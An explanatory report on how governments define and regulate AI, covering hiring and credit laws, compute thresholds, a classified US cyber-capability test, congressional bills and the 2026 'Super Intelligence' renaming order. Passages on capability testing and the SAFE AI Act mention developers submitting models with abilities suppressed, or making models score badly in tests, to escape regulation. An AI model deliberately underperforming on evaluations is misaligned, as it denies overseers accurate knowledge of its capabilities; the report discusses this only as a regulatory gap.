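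Comparing machines with people can lead officials to overlook ordinary software. Eighty per cent of the researchers agreed that automated licence-plate readers rely on AI, and 74 per cent said the same of software that compares police booking photographs. In earlier research by members of the same team, city employees had not thought of either as AI. A city law on "AI" that those employees had to interpret might have missed both surveillance tools.

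The researchers did not always agree, and only 60 per cent thought a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, was AI. The policy documents were mostly guidelines and statements of principle, which need less precision than a statute.

### The case for a common definition

Schuett wanted policymakers to stop using a definition of AI, but Krafft and colleagues concluded that policymakers needed a better one and recommended the OECD's 2019 wording, which covers software already in use. It covers a licence-plate reader, for example, because the reader makes recommendations that influence what the police do. Legislators in the European Union and the United States have since used much of this wording, so the gap that Krafft and colleagues found has probably narrowed, at least in statutes.

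Supporters of a common definition want AI to mean the same thing across laws and countries. A company selling the same product in several markets would have to determine only once whether it counts as AI, and one country's regulator could more easily rely on another's tests. The United States has used differing definitions. A 2019 defence law, which Schuett quotes, defines AI in five alternative ways, one of which covers systems designed "to think or act like a human". An old expert system for planning could meet that definition but would probably not meet the 2021 one.

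A general definition can also cover uses that nobody thought to list. The EU's rule that people must be told when they are talking to a machine applies to chatbots built for any purpose, including purposes that did not exist when legislators wrote the rule.

Copying a definition of AI does not guarantee that it will be interpreted the same way. The OECD and the European Commission, for example, read the word "infer" differently. Countries can also agree on a definition of something narrower than AI. Two governments that regulate credit scoring could share a definition of a credit score without discussing whether the software behind it is intelligent.

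### Hiring software in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, regulates software by its role in a decision. The law lists AI as just one of four possible sources of a computational process, along with machine learning, statistical modelling and data analytics, so a supplier gains little by proving that its product is not AI. The law applies if the product assigns candidates a simplified output, such as a score or a ranking, that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion.

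As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes, employers may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit in the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The main calculation is an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50 per cent of male applicants and 40 per cent of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.8. The city's rules leave many details to the auditor, including how to access the software and how to interpret the evidence. The law does not require employers to act if an audit finds a large disparity.

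"Substantially assist" could describe almost any score that a recruiter looks at. In 2023 the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted rules that narrowed the phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

If an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 30 per cent and references 30 per cent, the law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer changes the weights to 33, 34 and 33 per cent, the law no longer applies, although the software will usually affect who gets the job almost as much. Many employers do not use fixed weights, and they can simply say that the interview mattered more.

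The technique hardly mattered in the law the council wrote, but the department's rules made it matter again by defining the four techniques. Under the rules, a computer must have identified at least some of the inputs, or how much each one matters, in order to make the results more accurate. A scoring formula that a personnel manager wrote by hand is therefore outside the law, as it would be outside the EU's AI Act.

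*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It cites Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months. That is very few given New York's many thousands of employers, but it does not show how many broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may give the score too little weight for the law to apply, or may be ignoring the law, and a job applicant cannot tell which.

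A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the city often could not tell either. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, perhaps because few applicants know when software has scored them. Poor enforcement would have weakened any definition, but this one is especially hard to enforce because an inspector has to find out how much a score influenced somebody's decision.

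### Automated decisions in Europe, California and Colorado

Europe has regulated automated decisions for longer than it has regulated AI. Under Article 22 of its data protection law, which has applied since 2018, people have the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect, such as the refusal of a loan. The right applies whatever technique the software uses, but there are exceptions, for instance when the person has given explicit consent.

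A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it, although SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. A credit score based on logistic regression can therefore fall under Article 22 even if the European Commission decides that it is not AI.

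The California Privacy Protection Agency's draft rules on automated decisions covered technology that "substantially" helped a person decide, for example by producing a score that was a key factor. After businesses objected, the agency limited its final rules, approved in September 2025, to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It also removed its definition of AI. The agency's staff estimated that nine in ten businesses covered by the earlier draft would no longer have to comply. Removing the definition contributed little to this reduction, because the draft had applied to automated decisions whether or not they involved AI.

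A Californian lender can now avoid these rules by involving a person in each decision. That person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the result. Customers may then get much of the protection the rules were meant to provide. An employee who handles 200 applications an hour is probably not doing this analysis, so the rules should still apply, but a rejected customer has no way of knowing that.

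Another California agency kept a broad definition. Since October 2025, the Civil Rights Council's employment rules have covered any computational process that makes or "facilitates" a decision about a worker. The rules mostly apply an existing ban on discrimination to software and require employers to keep records, so it costs employers relatively little if the rules cover an unimportant program. A broad definition costs them more when it triggers notices, opt-outs and risk assessments.

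Colorado's 2024 AI act defined AI in words close to the OECD's, then applied its main duties to systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before it had taken effect, legislators replaced it with a narrower law on "automated decision-making technology", which is due to start in January 2027. Businesses had fought the original act mainly because of duties such as impact assessments, so the new term was probably a small part of what they gained.

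A law that regulates a program's role in a decision avoids most arguments about which technique the program uses, but it can still be limited to one kind of decision or organisation. Local Law 144 concerns only employment, so it would not have covered Robodebt. California's privacy rules would not have covered it either, because they apply to businesses and not to welfare agencies.

### Counting training operations

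Laws about decisions do little to prevent someone from using a powerful general model to break into computer systems or design a weapon. For these risks, legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models to regulate. They assume models trained with more compute are usually more capable.

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate this number. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

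training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, is over the threshold at about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, while a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would be under it at about 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. American rules have used a threshold ten times higher.

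| | EU AI Act | US order of October 2023 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup>, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Main duties | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | Report training plans and safety tests to the government | Publish safety information, report incidents |
| Other test | The Commission can add models below the line | None | More duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
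| Status | In force | Revoked in January 2025 | In force since January 2026 |

The larger Llama model is well over the European threshold but used less than 40 per cent of the computing needed to reach the American one. Meta would therefore have had duties for the model in Europe that it did not have in California.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares California's SB 53 with similar laws in New York and Illinois. All three provide for transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect how other governments regulate AI.

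A compute threshold is practical because developers can calculate how much compute they will use before they start training, and nobody has to decide whether a piece of software is intelligent. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act still define AI, but a company that has used 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a language model is unlikely to argue that the result is not AI, so the definition excludes almost nothing at that scale.

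### How developers can stay below the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute, so a compute threshold can miss capable models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with 671 billion parameters that used only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula, applied to the parameters in use, gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. DeepSeek reported that its model outscored Llama 3.1 on most tests. The EU's threshold would have covered Llama 3.1 but not DeepSeek's model, which used less than a tenth of the computing.

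DeepSeek's result was part of a longer trend. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in less than three years. A developer could then match a model over the American threshold while staying under the European one. The estimate is uncertain and the pace may change, but any fixed threshold would cover a shrinking share of the models with a given capability.

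Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method known as distillation. The small model gains some of the large one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. A company can also further train a model that someone else has published. The European Commission's guidelines treat that company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

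Measuring training compute also leaves out the computing done when someone uses a model. SB 53 counts the reinforcement learning that developers now use heavily to improve a model's reasoning, along with later fine-tuning. But a model can also solve harder problems if it works on each one for longer, or if it tries a thousand answers and keeps the best, and this does not count as training. Two companies could get very different results from the same model, with the same training compute, if one ran it for a second per question and the other for an hour.

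A threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more universities and small companies can afford 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a model of that size may no longer be among the most capable or the most dangerous. The Commission can change the EU's threshold, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year. But any threshold low enough to cover unusually efficient models would also cover ordinary ones.

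### A classified test of capability

In 2026 the US government began to select AI models by what they can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, told officials to develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of models' advanced cyber capabilities. It also told them to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

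The order uses the term "AI" throughout but does not define it. A definition is hardly necessary, since the order covers a model only when the director of the NSA designates it. The designation depends on the test result, so a developer cannot avoid it by training more efficiently, and a small model that is exceptionally good at hacking could qualify.

The order asked officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Those partners would use the model to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The section on frontier models states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new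 models.

The White House said in early August that the framework was complete, according to The Next Web. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that several large technology companies discussed it in Washington on 4 August, but that the government did not plan to publish it. Two days later, Fortune (2026) wrote that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but that the public and much of the industry still did not know the threshold, which models were covered or who the trusted partners were. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* shows that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

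Keeping a test of hacking ability secret has some advantages. Criminals could learn from a published test which skills the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train a model to score just below a known threshold. But a small developer that was not at the meeting cannot tell whether its next model is likely to qualify without asking the government. Outsiders also cannot check whether officials treat similar models alike.

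The framework may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. *The Many Open Questions*, an article on the legal website Lawfare (Conner, 2026), calls it a "de facto" licensing system but notes that its coverage was still unclear in October. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), also treats government approval before release as the administration's current approach. It reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company that depends on the government's goodwill might find it hard to refuse such requests, even if the order allows it to.

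Capability tests have limits that publication would not remove. A test of cyber skills is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, because a model often performs better with the right software tools, more attempts or more time. A developer could try to avoid designation by submitting a model with some of its abilities suppressed and restoring them later. Testing also has to wait until the model exists, whereas a developer can calculate training compute in advance.

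### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress are also targeting particular developers and models rather than AI in general, in some cases by company size. According to a news report carried by ArcaMax, a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required "large frontier developers" to publish safety frameworks, and defined them as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. SB 53 uses the same figure. The original FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July, also based duties on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Franklin said it would focus only on a "handful of companies".

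Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, but it is a poor measure of danger. A revenue test protects small businesses from paperwork, but it would also exempt a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and trained a very powerful model before selling anything.

By early December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious proposals, none yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Schiff's press release describes the bill's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", a phrase a regulator would have to turn into measurable criteria.

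A rule that takes effect on release does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use. The company could have its best model write software or carry out research for months without selling access to anyone. The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would close this gap by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally as well as before release. Its sponsors are two Democrats and a Republican, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes their outline.

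The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to directly address AI that helps to build its successors. Schuett had suggested writing laws about this ability, which he thought would be easier to define than general intelligence. He proposed defining it as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". Read literally, that includes Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which learned from its own games, so a law would need to specify what kind of improvement it covers.

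Combining limits on capability with limits on inputs would make the SAFE AI Act harder to escape than a single threshold. A developer that trained its models more efficiently could still exceed the limit on capability, and one that deliberately made its models score badly in tests would still have to account for its computing. But most of the measures would not start until 18 months after the bill became law. If training kept getting more efficient at the rate Epoch AI estimated, developers could by then match a given model's performance with about a fifth of the computing.

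## When governments change the name

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (SI), without changing which systems any law covers. When Britain and the United States each renamed an AI safety institute in 2025, their governments also announced new priorities.

### The order of 29 September 2026

Trump first proposed the change in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. The order cites no other consultation.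 The vote could not show that anyone preferred the new name to the old one, because "artificial intelligence" was not an option. Trump's followers are also not a representative sample of the public.

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), executive order 14434, tells agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. A press release about a new AI research programme, for example, should call it an SI programme. The order exempts documents that agencies have already issued, including regulations, contracts and grants, and it applies only as far as the law permits. It sets no date for the switch, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out, so an agency whose website still says "AI" is not violating the order.

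One passage goes further and commits agencies not to "acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Read literally, this might let an official ignore a letter that asks about AI, but an executive order cannot override the Freedom of Information Act and other statutes that oblige agencies to answer certain requests, regardless of their wording.

The order defines Super Intelligence (SI) as whatever 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3) already defines as artificial intelligence. The law firm Wiley concludes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes federal terminology, but that federal law will cover the same technologies unless Congress amends the statutes. Even software as simple as a logistic regression that produces a lender's credit scores fits the definition, so a federal agency that writes about it should now call it Super Intelligence.

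The statutes still use the old name. The same chapter of the Code provides for a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee and a Department of Energy artificial intelligence research program. Congress chose those names, so Trump cannot change them by executive order. The same limit applied in September 2025, when he authorised the Department of Defense to call itself the Department of War. The department may use that title in public, but its legal name is still the Department of Defense.

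### The case for a new name

The order's main argument is that the technology has outgrown its name. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes its claim that American innovators' technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first used the term "artificial intelligence". According to the order, frontier systems not only imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence but also help people create things and make discoveries that were previously impossible. Stanciuc summarises a White House fact sheet, which adds that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking.

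The Dartmouth proposal described simulating intelligence, though McCarthy later played down copying human behaviour. Others objected that "artificial" sounds fake before Trump did, as the textbook title *Computational Intelligence* shows. But unlike "computational", which describes how a machine produces its results, "super" describes how good the results are, so it is accurate only for systems that are good enough.

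The argument from capability is therefore much stronger for the most advanced models than for the rest of what the order covers. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Giella that the new term acknowledges where the industry is already heading. That defends the name as a forecast, whereas Trump defended it as a description on 4 December, calling it "a much more accurate term". He added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful.

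### The definition Kratsios was to propose

The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislation that would define SI in federal law. He also had to consider whether to change the existing definition of AI or replace it with the new one. It is unclear whether he met the 28 November deadline, since the draft was to go to the President and he could have delivered it without the public seeing it. Giella, writing on 6 December, still gave the order's definition.

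The effect of a new definition would depend on how much it differed from the old one. If Congress kept the existing text and changed only the label, the law would cover the same systems, though lawmakers would have to make matching corrections in other statutes. Congress could also modernise the text, for instance by removing the phrase "human-defined objectives", which the OECD dropped in 2023. Or it could limit SI to the most advanced systems, which would suit the name far better but would change what the law covers.

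Wiley's lawyers expect any changes to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise AI research at the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. They also mention AI standards work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Suppose one of these laws pays for research on forecasting floods with machine learning. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in that law with a narrowly defined "SI", the flood research might no longer qualify. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping a separate definition of AI, but then the government would need both names.

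Wiley's lawyers look for clues to the administration's thinking in a speech that Kratsios gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Kratsios said that advances in SI could bring economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. He also described American work on testing models and coordinating cybersecurity. The speech is a better guide to the policies he favours than to the wording of a definition. Someone who wants light regulation might prefer a narrow definition in a law that imposes duties and a broad one in a law that funds research.

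### How officials and politicians responded

NIST soon posted a statement that it was updating its communications to include the new term. But three days after Trump signed the order, the White House website still had the heading "Lead the World in AI", according to Inside the Suits. On 8 October Trump wrote that anyone who said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". Axios reported that the White House had not stopped using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). Later that month Trump promised to remove the term from relevant documents. It was unclear whether he meant documents outside the federal government, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026).

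By early December officials were mostly complying, but Giella found several large departments using both names. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the global supply chain for AI, calls it the department's flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their names. Researchers may well have named these projects before the order, so the mixture is weak evidence of resistance.

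On 30 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed executive order N-10-26, which directs state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever terms the federal government adopts. This keeps the agencies' wording consistent with state laws such as SB 53, which defines AI. A company in California may now find the same software called "SI" in a federal document and "AI" in a state one.

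Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer who advises on privacy and AI, regards this as a practical problem for the people who run companies' compliance programmes. She explains in *AI by any other name?* that the legal definitions have not changed for now. But a contractor whose internal policy covers "AI tools" might not realise that a federal request for information about "SI" concerns the same tools. The contractor can solve this by stating in the policy that the terms are equivalent, though that statement will be wrong if Congress later adopts a narrower definition of SI.

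Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote on 1 December that from next year Congress would not call artificial intelligence "SI". He made an exception for large language models that are close to "the high bar of super intelligence" or have reached it. Lieu therefore objected to using the term for systems far from its established meaning.

### Two meanings of superintelligence

The phrase Trump chose was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*. It means a system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the word widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which was largely about how people might lose control of such a system. AI companies usually write it as one word, while the order uses two capitalized words. The two forms sound the same, and writers often miss the difference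 in spelling. Giella's headline and the summary above Dickey's article both use the single word for the name in the order.

The two meanings cover very different systems:

| System | "Super Intelligence" in the order | Superintelligence in technical usage |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded benefits calculator | Probably not | No |
| Credit score from logistic regression | Yes | No |
| Chatbot that runs on a large language model | Yes | Generally not |
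| System that outperforms the best people in almost every field | Yes | Yes |

In the same week as Lieu's statement, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute had been campaigning for a similar ban since October 2025. If "superintelligence" had its technical meaning, the ban would stop developers from building a kind of system that most of them say does not exist yet. If the ban used the order's definition, it would also outlaw credit scores and spam filters.

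A court would be unlikely to make this mistake with a carefully written law. A statute banning superintelligence would presumably define it, and an order about what agencies call AI in their own documents could not change that definition. The danger would be greater if Congress accepted a broad legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and later passed a law about "superintelligence" without defining the word. A company could then argue that Congress meant the same thing both times, and that the law was too sweeping to enforce as written.

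Confusion could affect the political debate before anyone drafts a law. An opponent of a ban on superintelligence could claim that it would stop hospitals from using software to read scans, and the federal government's current vocabulary would make the claim sound plausible. That vocabulary also makes warnings harder to understand. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of superintelligence a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. Someone who knew the word only from government websites might think Wang was describing software already in use. Federal officials who want to discuss the systems Wang meant now need another term for them.

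### Whether the new name promotes the industry

Politico described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). Other events that day support this interpretation. The White House presented an accord with the industry, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

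Stanciuc writes that Trump posted two pages online with his signature and those of six technology leaders, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The pages may belong to the accord, since an executive order needs only the President's signature. The signatures show that the companies' leaders were closely involved in the event, but not that any of them had asked for a new name.

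A government that wanted to make AI more popular had good reason to try, because most Americans had said in the AP-NORC poll, which finished the day before, that AI was developing too fast. Still, a flattering name could easily make AI less popular. Langer and colleagues' experiments suggest that a name can make software sound more competent without making people trust it more. "Super Intelligence" implies even more competence than "artificial intelligence", and people who have read about the dangers of superintelligence may find it more alarming than "AI". But the government is also using the name for harmless things, including a competition for children, and hearing it often in such settings could make a frightening word seem ordinary.

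A survey experiment that compared "AI", "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" could test these possibilities. The results would be harder to interpret than in earlier experiments, because Trump has made the choice of word a sign of political loyalty. If the new name raised Republicans' trust by ten points and lowered Democrats' by ten, an average over equal numbers of both would show no effect. Researchers would have to report the parties separately, and even then they might be measuring opinions of Trump. Repeating the experiment in a country where few people have heard of the order would help. Internet search figures are a poor substitute, because someone who searches for "super intelligence" may only want to read about the order.

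Historians of the name have always lacked a case in which only the word changes, and the order doesn't provide one, because the accord arrived on the same day as the new name. California refused the change and its agencies kept the old word, but comparing the state with the rest of the country doesn't isolate the name's effect either, because Californians also read federal announcements. A change in public opinion after September could therefore have many causes.

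The effect on counts of AI grants would be easier to trace. The OECD team drew up its list of AI search terms before the order, so a count that uses the list might miss a new American grant whose description uses only the term "Super Intelligence". Analysts can prevent this by adding the new term to their lists, if they notice the problem.

Advertisers may also be tempted to use the new name. A company that sells a simple program as "super intelligence" could argue that the federal government uses the same words for the same kind of software. The FTC would probably not be persuaded, since few customers know the definition in section 9401(3). The company would have a stronger argument if it was only answering a federal request for bids that used the term "SI".

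### The safety institutes renamed in 2025

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its original remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility of humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

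In this case, the new name gave some indication of what the institute would do. "Safety" can cover an unfair hiring program as well as a dangerous weapon, whereas "security" usually suggests protection against an attacker. But Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, and much of it did continue. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A system can be badly aligned even if no one attacks it, so this research fits the old name at least as well as the new one.

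The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, at about the same time as the British one. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and would make voluntary agreements with developers. It would also look for security risks in foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome regulation of American technology by other governments.

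The American change went further than the British one because it dropped "safety" from the name without a substitute and added the promotion of American companies to the centre's stated duties. The centre still tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek weaker than American models and easier to misuse. The evaluation combined a familiar kind of safety test with the new interest in foreign competitors.

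Ministers in both countries had already decided on different priorities and chose names to match, so the institutes would probably have dropped or added the same work even if they had kept the word "safety". The names may still have influenced people outside the institutes. A specialist in algorithmic bias looking for a job in 2025 would have had less reason to apply to an institute for "security", and a few years of such decisions could change an institute's expertise in ways that a later minister would struggle to reverse.
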